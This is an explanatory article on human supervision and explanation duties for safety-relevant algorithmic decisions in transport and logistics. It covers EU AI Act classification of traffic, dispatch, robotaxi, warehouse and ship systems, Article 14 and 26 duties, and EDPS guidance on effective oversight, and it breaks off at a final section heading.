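# Human supervision and explanation duties for algorithmic decisions that affect safety in transport and logistics

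## What do supervision and explanation mean for decisions in transport and logistics?

An algorithmic decision is a choice that software makes, or prepares for a person to make, by applying rules or a statistical model to data. In transport and logistics, such software brakes lorries, warns air traffic controllers, sets delivery routes and picks vehicles for roadside checks. Many of these decisions affect safety, and lawmakers have attached two duties to them. Human oversight, or supervision, means that people watch over a system while it is in use and can understand, correct or stop it. Explanation means telling those people, and often the people whom a decision affects, how the system reached its result.

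The ideas of supervision and explanation also apply to automated decisions made without artificial intelligence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, counts simple programmed rules as automated decision-making alongside machine learning. The difference affects which law applies, since the EU's AI Act covers only AI systems. Either way, a driver or controller faces much the same problem of judging whether to accept a machine's result.

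### Four kinds of decision

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) distinguishes human intervention in continuous real-time control, as in cars and aircraft, from intervention in case-by-case decisions, such as a warehouse system's orders. Some uses, such as software that predicts machine faults, fall in between, because the software monitors continuously but the plant operator deals with each warning as a separate case. Transport safety requires finer distinctions, because who can intervene and who gets hurt depend on the kind of decision.

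| Kind of decision | Example | Who can intervene | Who bears an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of a moving vehicle | Automatic emergency braking in a lorry | The driver | The driver and people ahead, if the lorry brakes too late; traffic behind, if it brakes without cause |
| Advice to an operator | A warning to an air traffic controller that two aircraft will pass too close | The controller | Passengers and crews of both aircraft |
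| Management of work | A dispatch system that sets a driver's route and deadlines | The dispatcher, and the driver as far as the employer allows | The driver, through fatigue or pressure to hurry; other road users |
| Decisions by authorities | Selection of a lorry for inspection | The inspector or the agency | The haulier, if inspectors stop a sound lorry; other road users, if an unsafe one drives on |

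Errors in dispatch and inspection are harder to see than errors in braking. When software sets a deadline that leaves no slack, nothing visible happens at the time. The driver may become tired hours later, but few people would trace that back to the schedule. If the software that selects vehicles for inspection passes over an unsafe lorry, nobody complains, because nobody knows that an inspection would have found anything.

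### How much time a person has

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) lists three reasons why supervisors may fail to catch errors: they rely too much on the system, lack time, or lack the knowledge to challenge it. The time available to supervisors is the easiest of these to compare across transport, and it varies greatly.

Emergency braking leaves the least time for human supervision. *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems (AEBS) for Heavy Vehicles*, a presentation by Seiniger (2021) from Germany's federal highway research institute, reports that these systems typically start to brake one to two seconds before a predicted crash. The driver can always override them, since the prediction may be wrong, but needs much of that time just to notice what is happening. That leaves perhaps a fraction of a second for judgement. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a paper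 on the different roles people play around AI systems, therefore treats emergency braking as too fast for real-time correction. International rules have moved further towards braking without waiting for the driver. A revision of UN Regulation 131, which governs emergency braking in lorries and coaches, provided for much stronger braking for stationary objects even when the driver has had no warning, as the car-parts industry association CLEPA reported in *UN to strengthen and extend use of Advanced Emergency Braking System*. There may be no time for a warning if vehicles ahead suddenly brake hard.

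A conflict alert gives an air traffic controller up to two minutes' warning. According to SESAR JU, the EU's partnership for air traffic research, controllers must assess the alert immediately and act on it. The tuning of the alert matters as much as the warning time. Developers have to limit false alerts without missing real conflicts, which is hardest near airports, where aircraft fly closer together and turn more often.

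Supervisors in the same control room have longer to consider advice on splitting and merging sectors, the blocks of airspace that they assign to controllers. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) puts the time for these decisions at one to two hours when the cause is foreseeable, such as planned military use of the airspace, and at minutes when a controller falls ill or an emergency occurs. For railways, the paper gives minutes for responding to an accident or technical failure, and from minutes to a few hours for rerouting trains around a temporary obstruction.

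These figures overstate the time for thought, because an action also takes time to work. For power grids, Mussi and colleagues describe a "Last Time To Decide":

last time to decide = deadline − lead time of the action

The same idea applies to the conflict warning. Suppose the alert comes 120 seconds before two aircraft would pass too close, and the radio instruction, the pilot's reply and the turn together need 50 seconds to take effect. The controller has 70 seconds to notice the alert, understand it, check it and choose a response. If that takes 80 seconds, supervision fails even though the software, the radio and the controller have all performed as their designers and trainers expected.

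Dispatch and inspection decisions allow more time for supervision, and each can be supervised over more than one timescale. A dispatcher can check a route in the minutes or hours before the driver leaves and can still change it by telephone during the shift, but it takes many shifts to see whether the software generally sets deadlines that are too tight. A roadside inspector has minutes at most to decide whether to wave a lorry in, while an agency drawing up a list of hauliers to visit may have days or weeks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers from computer science, psychology and law, describes longer-term supervision of this sort, which works on aggregate data over days or weeks to prevent future harm.

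People may not review a decision carefully even when it isn't urgent. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Poland's employment offices could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, and they weren't working under emergency conditions. But the EDPS reports that heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines limited their ability to intervene, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. A dispatcher who has to release hundreds of routes before six in the morning could easily end up in the same position.

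### In the loop, on the loop and after the event

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux liken approval to a gate and intervention to a switch. The process stops if nobody opens the gate but continues if nobody uses the switch.

The same paper discusses an established scale of automation levels, on which requiring human approval and allowing a human veto are only one level apart. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. An inattentive supervisor therefore causes a delay at level five but lets an error through at level six.

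One vehicle can combine several arrangements. In an example from Baum and Laux, a car asks for confirmation before it changes lane, chooses its own route around traffic unless the person objects, and brakes in an emergency without waiting for anyone. The person is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. They can influence emergency braking only in advance, such as by adjusting the sensitivity or the distance at which the brakes act, perhaps within legal limits. Baum and Laux accept such settings as a form of human involvement, rather than just part of the design, as long as people can revise them in light of how the system behaves.

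Review after the event means that a person examines past decisions, through logs or a sample of cases, and changes how the system will behave in future. A check counts as review after the event if the person can no longer act before the decision takes effect, however much time has passed since the system made it. An agency that studies last month's stops is reviewing after the event. If it checks Monday's inspection list on the preceding Friday, it is exercising control in advance, because it can still remove a lorry from the list.

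Such review lets a few people cover many decisions, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that it will become more common as systems grow more autonomous. The EDPS warns that harm may already have occurred by the time of the review, and that errors in cases outside the sample may stay hidden. Such review is probably the only way to find a faulty pattern in dispatch or inspection decisions, but it comes too late to prevent a collision between two aircraft on converging courses.

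Sources use the terms for human oversight inconsistently, which causes confusion. In its guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, uses "on the loop" to mean intervention after a fully automated action. It advises against that arrangement for most high-risk uses and usually recommends that a person validate each action. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person with a switch may protect people better than someone who approves every output by routine. The disagreement is partly about words, since AESIA is concerned about harm that is difficult to reverse, and a supervisor who watches in real time can prevent some of it. On the rest, Baum and Laux have the better argument, because someone who clicks "approve" without looking adds a step without checking anything. AESIA also uses a broader term, "human in command", for the power to decide when and how to use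 a system, including whether to use it at all.

### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

The conflict warning also shows the difference between three terms that people often use interchangeably. Transparency means disclosing that a system is in use, what it is for, how it performs and what its limits are. A controller should know before the shift begins that the software compares aircraft tracks, looks no more than about two minutes ahead and sometimes raises false alarms.

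Interpretability concerns what an output means in its context. For example, a flashing symbol beside two aircraft means that they will come closer together than the rules allow if they stay on their present paths. They may not collide, and neither pilot has necessarily made a mistake.

Explainability is a system's ability to give people understandable, reliable and timely information on how it reached a result, a definition close to that of EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. In a simplified example, software alerts an air traffic controller to a possible conflict between two aircraft. The display might show that the software extended both tracks from their latest positions and found that one aircraft's descent would take it through the other's level. A controller who has just told the descending aircraft to level off can then see why the alert appeared and that it did not account for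 this instruction.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US standards institute NIST that is now under revision, distinguishes three terms by the questions they can answer: what happened (transparency), how the system made a decision (explainability), and why it made that decision and what the decision means for the user (interpretability). The EDPS uses the word differently. It calls a model "interpretable" when its workings are simple enough for people to follow directly, as with a short set of rules or a decision tree, and contrasts it with complex models that need separate techniques to explain them. A buyer who asks a supplier for an "interpretable" system should therefore say whether that means a simple model or a clear display.

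### How the two duties depend on each other

Gaube and colleagues hold that a person can intervene only if they can recognise that something needs doing and have the control to do it. Without understanding, a supervisor can only accept or reject an output blindly. If the supervisor accepts it merely because a machine produced it, the EDPS regards the decision as automated in effect, whoever signs it. A supervisor who rejects outputs blindly will dismiss correct warnings along with false ones.

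In aviation, the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and pilots hesitated or struggled to override it. The EDPS attributes this to limited transparency and inadequate training, and says the breakdown between pilots and automation contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

To prevent harm, explanation in turn requires supervision. If a lorry driver learns exactly why the dispatch software set an impossible deadline, this doesn't protect anyone on the road that day unless the driver can change the deadline or reach someone who can.

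An explanation does not always help people supervise a decision, usually because it comes too late. Its value depends on who receives it and what that person can still change. An account of the sensor reading that triggered a lorry's brakes is no use to the driver after the lorry has stopped, but it may help an accident investigator, or an engineer who has to decide whether the brakes react too readily.

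Supervision can also work without any explanation from the system. A safety operator who sees on camera that a warehouse robot is heading for a colleague can stop it without knowing how it chose its path. Baum and Laux use a warehouse fleet to illustrate a supervisor who judges independently of the machine's planning. Where decisions are fast, an independent view of the scene may be more useful than a good explanation of the software's reasoning. The EDPS warns that a coherent explanation can make a wrong output more convincing, and an independent view also guards against this.

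### The layers of rules

A single dispatch system for lorry drivers can fall under several overlapping layers of rules on supervision and explanation. The EU's general AI law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Its Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, which face the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. Data protection law applies where a system processes personal data, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses decisions based solely on automated processing. Labour law adds duties where software manages workers. Sector safety law governs the vehicle, aircraft, ship or train itself, as UN Regulation 131 does for lorry brakes, and can apply whether or not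 the software counts as AI. Technical standards turn the broad duties in these laws into requirements that engineers can test. The European draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, appeared on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October, according to the page for *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. The contents list that DIN published groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring, with separate clauses on reaction time and on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. A companion draft, which StandICT.eu describes under *AI trustworthiness framework*, deals with transparency.

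## Which transport and logistics systems does the EU AI Act cover, and from when?

Most of the AI Act's duties on supervision and explanation apply only to high-risk systems. Under Article 6, a system can qualify as high-risk through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as managing road traffic or evaluating workers, or through Annex I, which lists EU safety laws for products including cars, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment. Systems that qualify under Annex III must meet the Act's requirements directly, but the requirements will apply to most vehicles and craft under Annex I only once the EU has written them into other laws.

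The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of the European Parliament and Council (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, these dates are 16 and 12 months later than first planned.

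The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed help with classification. It appeared on 19 May, two months before the Omnibus became law. Guidelines do not bind the courts, but market surveillance authorities will use them as a starting point, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), an article by a compliance vendor. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, so some of the interpretations below may change.

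### Annex III: road traffic and the management of workers

Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including road traffic. It does not mention rail, air or water traffic. Software that warns an air traffic controller of a conflict between aircraft therefore cannot be classified as high-risk under this point, although its failure could kill more people than the failure of a traffic light.

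The European Commission's draft narrows the point further with two conditions. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, which excludes software that only informs, organises or optimises. The organisation using it must also be a "critical entity", one that a member state has identified as essential under the EU's directive on the resilience of such organisations. The same software could therefore be high-risk on one road network but not on another. Suppliers may not know which applies, because a critical entity need not tell them its status. A buyer can still require compliance in the contract without giving the reason.

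Point 4 covers recruitment and the management of workers. Besides decisions on promotion, dismissal and terms of work, it includes software that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates people's performance. This is probably the most important entry in the Annex for logistics, since dispatch and warehouse software often does both. Among the narrower entries, point 5 covers the dispatch of emergency services such as ambulances, and point 1 covers emotion recognition, which the Act bans at work except for medical or safety reasons.

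A system covered by Annex III is still covered when a human takes part in the decision. The European Commission reasons that a person's involvement cannot change the system's purpose, and that human oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk status. A supplier must therefore make supervision possible even if a dispatcher approves every output.

### The exemptions, and why profiling rules them out

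Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk because it does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It prepares the ground for an assessment.

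Software that files delivery notes by depot would probably count as performing a procedural task. The European Commission regards scoring, ranking and other value judgements as going beyond such a task, so software that sorts drivers into "reliable" and "less reliable" would not qualify. A recommendation on a specific case also goes beyond preparatory work. Suppliers can't avoid these limits by splitting a product into harmless-looking modules, because authorities should assess the modules as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about someone.

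Providers make this assessment themselves. They must document it and register the system in an EU database, a duty that the Omnibus simplified but kept. A market surveillance authority can overrule them and fine a provider who misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk duties.

None of the four exemptions applies if the system profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability, behaviour or location. Predicting from past shifts whether a driver will arrive late is profiling, but merely recording that the driver holds a licence for heavy lorries is not. The European Commission gives the contrasting example of a customs system that rates the risk of consignments from their routing, contents and payment method, and so evaluates goods rather than a person.

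### Annex I: when is AI a safety component?

For the product route, an AI system must be a safety component of a regulated product, or be such a product itself. The product must also belong to a class that requires a third-party conformity assessment, an outside check before sale. The European Commission interprets this to include products whose manufacturers may avoid the outside check by following EU-recognised technical standards. Software supplied separately from the product, as an update or a remote service, can also qualify.

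A system can be a safety component because of its purpose or because its failure could cause harm. A camera system that stops a robot when somebody enters its work area qualifies because its purpose is protective. The European Commission also gives the example of a manufacturer that offers lane assistance only to make driving more pleasant. The lane assistance would still qualify, because a fault could steer the car into a collision.

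The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. Under Article 3(14), a component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. Under the new Article 6(1a), a system is not a safety component if its sole use is for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. However, Article 6(1b) restores safety-component status to any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. This limits the effect of the narrowing on software that moves heavy objects near people, because its failure could injure them.

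The definition covers harm to property as well as to people, while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. It isn't clear which provision prevails if a sorting system's failure could crush parcels but could not hurt anyone.

### Why much of transport meets the Act at second hand

Products in Section A of Annex I must meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements alongside their own safety law. Article 2(2) exempts products in Section B, which contains most transport law, from nearly all of the Act. As amended, it applies only Article 6(1) on classification, the new Article 60a on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws and set transitional rules.

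Articles 102 to 109 link the Act to the transport sectors by amending eight laws, which cover aviation security, farm vehicles, motorcycles, marine equipment, rail, motor vehicles, civil aviation and vehicle safety. When the Commission writes detailed rules for AI safety components under these laws, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. These include human oversight (Article 14) and transparency towards the organisation using the system (Article 13). The Omnibus added the Commission's duty to further articles of the civil aviation regulation.

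The obligation to "take into account" the requirements is weak. The Commission must consider them, but it can adapt them to the sector and has no deadline for finishing. The European Parliament and Council expect the sector laws to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". The obligation also does not cover Chapter III, Section 3, which contains the duties of deployers. Any duties that an airline or robotaxi company has towards its own supervising staff will therefore come from aviation or road law.

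A good argument for this arrangement is that authorities already examine aircraft and vehicles before anyone may use them, and a second set of approvals could conflict with the first. However, two systems whose failures are equally dangerous can be subject to very different duties for years, depending on how quickly each sector's rules change.

The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, on terms that bind the Commission more tightly. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the Act's requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They must also give a level of protection consistent with the Act and apply by 2 August 2028. There is no comparable deadline for cars, ships or trains.

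The Omnibus created a way to remove overlapping duties for products that remain in Section A. Under Article 2(13), the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where sector law already gives equal or better protection. Particular duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, a range that includes human oversight, can then cease to apply. This will have little effect on transport because the main transport products left in Section A are recreational boats and cableways.

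### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to meet them unless its design later changes significantly. The relevant date is when the first unit of a type and model went on sale, and the European Parliament and Council explain that the provider can keep selling units of the same design afterwards. If a supplier launches a dispatch tool in November 2027, it could sell the same tool in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

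This gives suppliers a reason to launch early and then leave the design unchanged. It is unclear how long they can do so, because the amended article doesn't define a significant change. Developers may retrain or update dispatch software every few weeks, and a small update could alter how it treats drivers more than a visible redesign would.

Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody has changed them. A road authority with older traffic-control software therefore has a deadline, while a private courier company may have no deadline for its older dispatch software.

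### Six systems, step by step

The table gives the most likely classification of each system.

| System | Route | Likely result | When duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive traffic lights | Annex III, point 2 | High-risk if a critical entity uses them | 2 December 2027 |
| A robotaxi's driving software | Annex I, Section B | High-risk, but vehicle law sets the duties | When vehicle rules include them |
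| Route optimiser | Usually none | Not high-risk | No high-risk duties |
| Dispatch tool that ranks drivers | Annex III, point 4 | High-risk, with no exemption | 2 December 2027 |
| Warehouse robot | Annex I, Section B | High-risk if its class requires third-party assessment | By 2 August 2028, through machinery law |
| Ship's collision-avoidance system | Annex I, Section B, if it is regulated marine equipment | High-risk or outside both routes | When marine equipment rules include them |

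**Adaptive traffic lights** are meant to manage road traffic, so point 2 is the first provision to check. It covers the software only if it is a safety component. The European Commission counts a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as a safety component, but not an analytics platform that studies traffic flow without directly triggering any change. The operator must also be a critical entity, which may exclude a town council for which traffic management is only a minor activity. No Article 6(3) exemption applies, because the software acts on the traffic instead of preparing a decision for someone else.

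Whether adaptive traffic lights have a safety function is open to dispute. Many cities buy them to shorten queues, and optimisation alone is not a safety function. The case for high-risk status is weaker if the AI only changes how long each light stays green and a separate device prevents two conflicting streams from getting green together. Under the same draft, authorities should consider such backups. The draft is also inconsistent about whether a component must be dispensable. The Commission includes a detector of overweight vehicles on bridges partly because the bridge can operate without it, yet excludes the traffic-flow platform for much the same reason.

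The draft guidelines also recognise an infrastructure component as a safety component only if it has a protective function. Article 6(1b), which the legislators adopted later, isn't limited to products and treats a component as a safety component if its failure would be dangerous. The final guidelines will have to reconcile the two.

**A robotaxi's driving software** controls one vehicle and does not manage the road network, so Annex III point 2 does not apply. It is high-risk under Annex I because it is part of a motor vehicle, its failure could kill someone, and the vehicle needs an authority's approval before sale. However, motor vehicles are in Section B of that annex, so high-risk status brings few direct duties. Article 60a lets member states permit real-world tests of such systems under a national framework if the tests also comply with vehicle law.

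Classification is harder when a vehicle's built-in software also scores a human driver for the employer, because the scoring falls under Annex III and the vehicle under Section B. The European Parliament and Council settled which assessment procedure applies when a product falls under both Section A and Annex III, but that rule does not cover Section B. The safer reading is that the Annex III duties still apply to the scoring, since an employer could otherwise avoid them by buying the software as part of a lorry.

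A **route optimiser** that arranges stops by distance, traffic and vehicle size doesn't manage public roads or allocate work according to anyone's behaviour, and it isn't normally part of a type-approved vehicle. It therefore falls outside both routes to high-risk status, even if it sets deadlines so tight that drivers become tired. The failure test doesn't change this, because it applies only to components of regulated products or infrastructure, not to all software whose errors might contribute to an accident.

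If the planner learns how fast each driver usually works and gives faster drivers more stops, however, it falls under point 4 because it allocates tasks based on individual behaviour.

**Dispatch tool that ranks drivers.** This is the clearest of the six cases. Ranking drivers by punctuality or customer ratings evaluates their performance, and using the ranking to assign jobs allocates tasks by individual behaviour. Point 4 covers both. Because the tool profiles drivers, the provider cannot rely on the Article 6(3) exemption by arguing that the ranking only prepares the dispatcher's decision.

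The boundary is less clear for a tool that offers each job to the nearest free driver. It processes personal location data, but a driver's position at one moment is weak evidence of their behaviour or traits. It probably falls outside the task-allocation part of point 4, unless it also takes into account how often a driver has refused jobs.

A warehouse robot is machinery. If its AI detects people and stops the robot, the AI has a safety function. If the AI only plans efficient paths, whether it counts as a safety component depends on whether a fault could drive the robot into a worker before an independent safety system stopped it. The AI is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if the robot or its safety component also belongs to a class for which the Machinery Regulation requires third-party assessment.

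A wireless connection should not bring the robot back into Section A through the radio equipment law, because Article 6(1c) disregards third-party assessments required solely because of risks such as radio interference, if those risks do not affect health and safety. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 (Chambers, *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, 2026), so manufacturers may work under it for more than 18 months before the AI additions take effect.

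**A ship's collision-avoidance system** is not covered by Annex III, because point 2 covers road traffic and the European Commission expressly excludes waterways. Whether Annex I covers it depends on whether it is marine equipment under Directive 2014/90/EU, which applies to equipment that international conventions require flag states to approve. A ship's radar qualifies, but new software that proposes or carries out evasive manoeuvres may not fit any existing category. Neither annex would then cover it, despite the danger if it fails. The Commission's draft has no shipping example that would settle the matter.

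The same software could come under Section A if it is used on a recreational boat of up to 24 metres. If the boat's class requires third-party assessment, the provider would have to meet the Act's requirements directly from 2 August 2028. The provider's duties under the Act could therefore be stricter than for the same software on a container ship.

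## What must a human supervisor be able to do under the AI Act?

Article 14 of the AI Act sets out what people must be able to do when they supervise a high-risk system, and Article 26 sets out what their organisation must do to support them. Suppose, for example, that software in a motorway control room reads traffic detectors and cameras, sets the speed limits on the overhead signs and closes lanes by showing a red cross, while an operator watches and can intervene. Suppose also that the software is high-risk under Annex III, so both articles will apply to it directly from December 2027.

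### What the provider must design

The AI Omnibus did not change Article 14, according to the consolidated text on the *Article 14* page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Paragraph 2 directs oversight in particular at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy. A provider that knows its software misreads wet roads should therefore correct the fault if it can, rather than rely on operators to notice each error.

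The aim also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a control room leaving the software in control during roadworks that it was not designed to handle.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Lowering a speed limit without cause delays drivers by a few minutes, but somebody may die if the software reopens a lane in which a car has broken down. The provider might therefore let the software change speed limits by itself but require an operator's approval before it reopens a lane. AESIA's guide adds, as a rule of thumb, that the less control a person has over a system, the stricter the other checks and the governance around it must be.

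The provider can build measures into the system, such as a manual control panel, where this is technically feasible. It can also, or instead, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that operators check the camera before they reopen a lane. Either way, the provider must identify the measures before the system goes on sale or into service.

### The five abilities

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable its supervisors to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

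First, a supervisor must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies. An operator should know, for instance, that the software detects queues well but may miss a single stationary car at night. If a broken detector reports an empty road during rush hour and the speed limit rises, the operator should be able to recognise the fault.

Supervisors must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. An operator who has approved 200 correct reopenings in a row may stop looking at the camera before approving the next one. Paragraph 4 requires the system to enable this awareness but does not require proof that supervisors resist the bias, so a warning in the training manual might be enough.

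Third, the supervisor must be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available. If the screen shows "obstruction 80%", the operator needs to know whether this is the probability that something is blocking the lane or the share of the lane that is blocked. Article 13, which covers the information that deployers receive, supports this ability.

Fourth, a supervisor must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For example, the operator might switch the software off for a section with roadworks, ignore a proposal to reopen a lane, replace a limit of 100 km/h with 60, or close a lane again after the software has opened it. If the control panel allows only some of these actions, the operator could be unable to take the one needed in an emergency.

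Finally, the supervisor must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it, with a button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. That state is hard to define for a motorway. Drivers may accelerate towards a queue if the signs go blank, and if the signs freeze, an open lane stays open even when a car has just broken down in it. A sensible design might keep existing closures, lower the speed limits and alert the operator, but the provider has to plan this in advance because nobody can work it out in the seconds after pressing the button.

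### What the deployer must add

The European Commission's *Article 26*, another page of the same guide, sets out the deployer's duties. The motorway company must take technical and organisational measures to use the software according to its instructions. It must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An operator who must phone a manager before closing a lane probably lacks the authority, even if well trained. The company can decide how to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the provider's measures.

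To the extent that the company controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. For example, a company that owns the roadside detectors can hardly blame the software for their readings if it has failed to maintain them.

The company must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The company can realistically suspend use only if the control room can run the signs by hand, so it needs enough staff trained for a task they may rarely perform.

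Finally, the company must keep the automatically generated logs that it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An investigation or a lawsuit after a crash can easily last longer than six months. The automatic logs may also omit the operator's reasons for an override, so those reasons may be lost unless the company records them separately.

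A weaker duty on training applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure the AI literacy of their staff, meaning the skills and knowledge to make informed decisions about AI. Since the AI Omnibus, they must only take measures to help staff develop AI literacy, taking into account people's knowledge and experience and the context of use. They need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies and the variety of organisations the old duty covered.

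The change matters less in the control room, because Article 26 still requires supervisors there to be trained and competent. The loss is greater for a dispatcher who supervises software outside the high-risk category, such as a route optimiser that sets tight deadlines. That dispatcher may have no stronger claim to training under the AI Act than Article 4 provides.

### When is oversight "effective"?

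Article 14 uses the word "effectively" without defining it. It sets no minimum time for a decision, no share of errors that supervisors must catch, and no limit on how many systems or kilometres of road one person may watch. It specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, where at least two must confirm a match, with exceptions for uses such as law enforcement.

Corrêa and colleagues distinguish two problems with human supervision. Supervisors may lack the time, training or authority to do more than a formality, or they may have all three and still fail to detect the system's errors. An organisation can solve the first problem with staff and procedures, but the second may persist whatever it does.

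The EU's Court of Justice has dealt mainly with the first, in data protection cases. Corrêa and colleagues report that in *SCHUFA*, a case on credit scores, the Court emphasised that human involvement must be able to influence the outcome. In an earlier case on airline passenger data, it required clear and precise rules to guide the officials who review automated matches. Neither judgment sets a minimum accuracy rate for reviewers.

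This leaves two ways to read Article 14. If "effective" describes a capability, the motorway software complies when a trained operator could cancel a wrong reopening in time. If it describes a result, operators must actually cancel enough wrong reopenings. The wording of paragraph 4 favours the first reading, since it describes what supervisors "are enabled" to do. But paragraph 2 aims to reduce risk, and a control that operators rarely manage to use in time does little to reduce it. Tests with real operators should therefore count as evidence even on the first reading.

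Organisations also need to choose the right measure of oversight. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's account of a later EDPS checklist for EU institutions, lists override frequency, error-detection rates and reaction times among possible indicators. It warns that very few overrides may mean either that the system is excellent or that people rely on it too much.

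A moderate override rate can also be misleading. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 lane reopenings in a year, of which 50 are dangerous, and operators reject 50. If they reject exactly the dangerous ones, supervision works perfectly. If only 10 of the rejected proposals are dangerous, operators let 40 dangerous reopenings through and keep 40 lanes closed unnecessarily. The override rate is 5% in both cases, but the error-detection rate falls from 100% to 20%. To know which case applies, the company has to check a sample of approved reopenings against what was actually on the road.

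### Twelve assumptions that the EDPS rejects

In its September 2025 paper on human oversight, the EDPS rejects twelve common assumptions. In the table, the first two are about the technology, the next seven are about how people and the technology interact, and the last three are about the people themselves. The control room examples are illustrative.

| Assumption | How it could fail in the control room |
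|---|---|
| The system will stay within the conditions its designers expected | Snow hides the lane markings on which the cameras rely |
| It will hand over control in unusual situations | It goes on setting limits after half its detectors fail |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | The operator sees a shadow on camera where the software has missed a car |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Operators approve every reopening without looking |
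| Operators have the authority to decide | Managers demand a written defence of every manual closure |
| People and machines work better together | Operator and software each leave a blocked lane to the other |
| Operators have suitable means to override | Changing one sign takes six menus |
| Transparency and explanations improve supervision | A clear explanation rests on a faulty detector |
| Supervision can make up for the system's shortcomings | The provider skips tests in fog because operators will be watching |
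| Operators know what to do | No procedure covers when to switch the software off |
| Operators are able to do it | After five quiet hours, one person must suddenly control 40 signs |
| Operators have fitting intentions | A bonus for short journey times discourages closures |

"Fitting intentions" means a commitment to reduce risk with the interests of everyone affected in mind. The EDPS takes the term from Sterz and colleagues, who list it as one of four conditions for effective oversight. The others are means to intervene, access to information and the freedom to override. Articles 14 and 26 address these three more or less directly, but neither mentions the incentives that shape intentions. The EDPS uses Robodebt, Australia's automated recovery of welfare payments between 2016 and 2019, to show why incentives matter. Staff had the power to review debt notices, but many processed them without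 proper review because targets rewarded volume.

The paper recommends that organisations give operators decent working conditions and enough time, protect them from reprisals when they override the system, and train them on examples of its failures. After an accident, organisations should look for causes in alarms, procedures and design before they blame the person at the controls. Where operators have no independent way to check a result, the EDPS favours models simple enough to follow directly. It also recommends feedback from affected people and external audits of how far operators depend on the system.

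Two of its proposals would suit a control room. One is to have operators record their own judgement before they see the software's, when time permits. The other is to test their attention with simulated events, as airport security does by projecting images of fictional threats into X-ray scans of baggage. A control room could show a simulated broken-down car on the operator's screen, provided it cannot change the real signs.

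The EDPS also recommends the four-eyes principle, under which a second person checks a decision or assesses the case independently. There is time for a second opinion before a lane reopens, but waiting for one before closing a lane with a stationary car in it would add to the danger. Many of the paper's examples come from welfare, policing and medicine, where reviewers often have longer to think. Its measures are recommendations, since the EDPS states that it is not offering a legal interpretation. The EDPS also calls for standard metrics to find out whether oversight works.

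### Does Article 14 ask individuals to repair bad systems?

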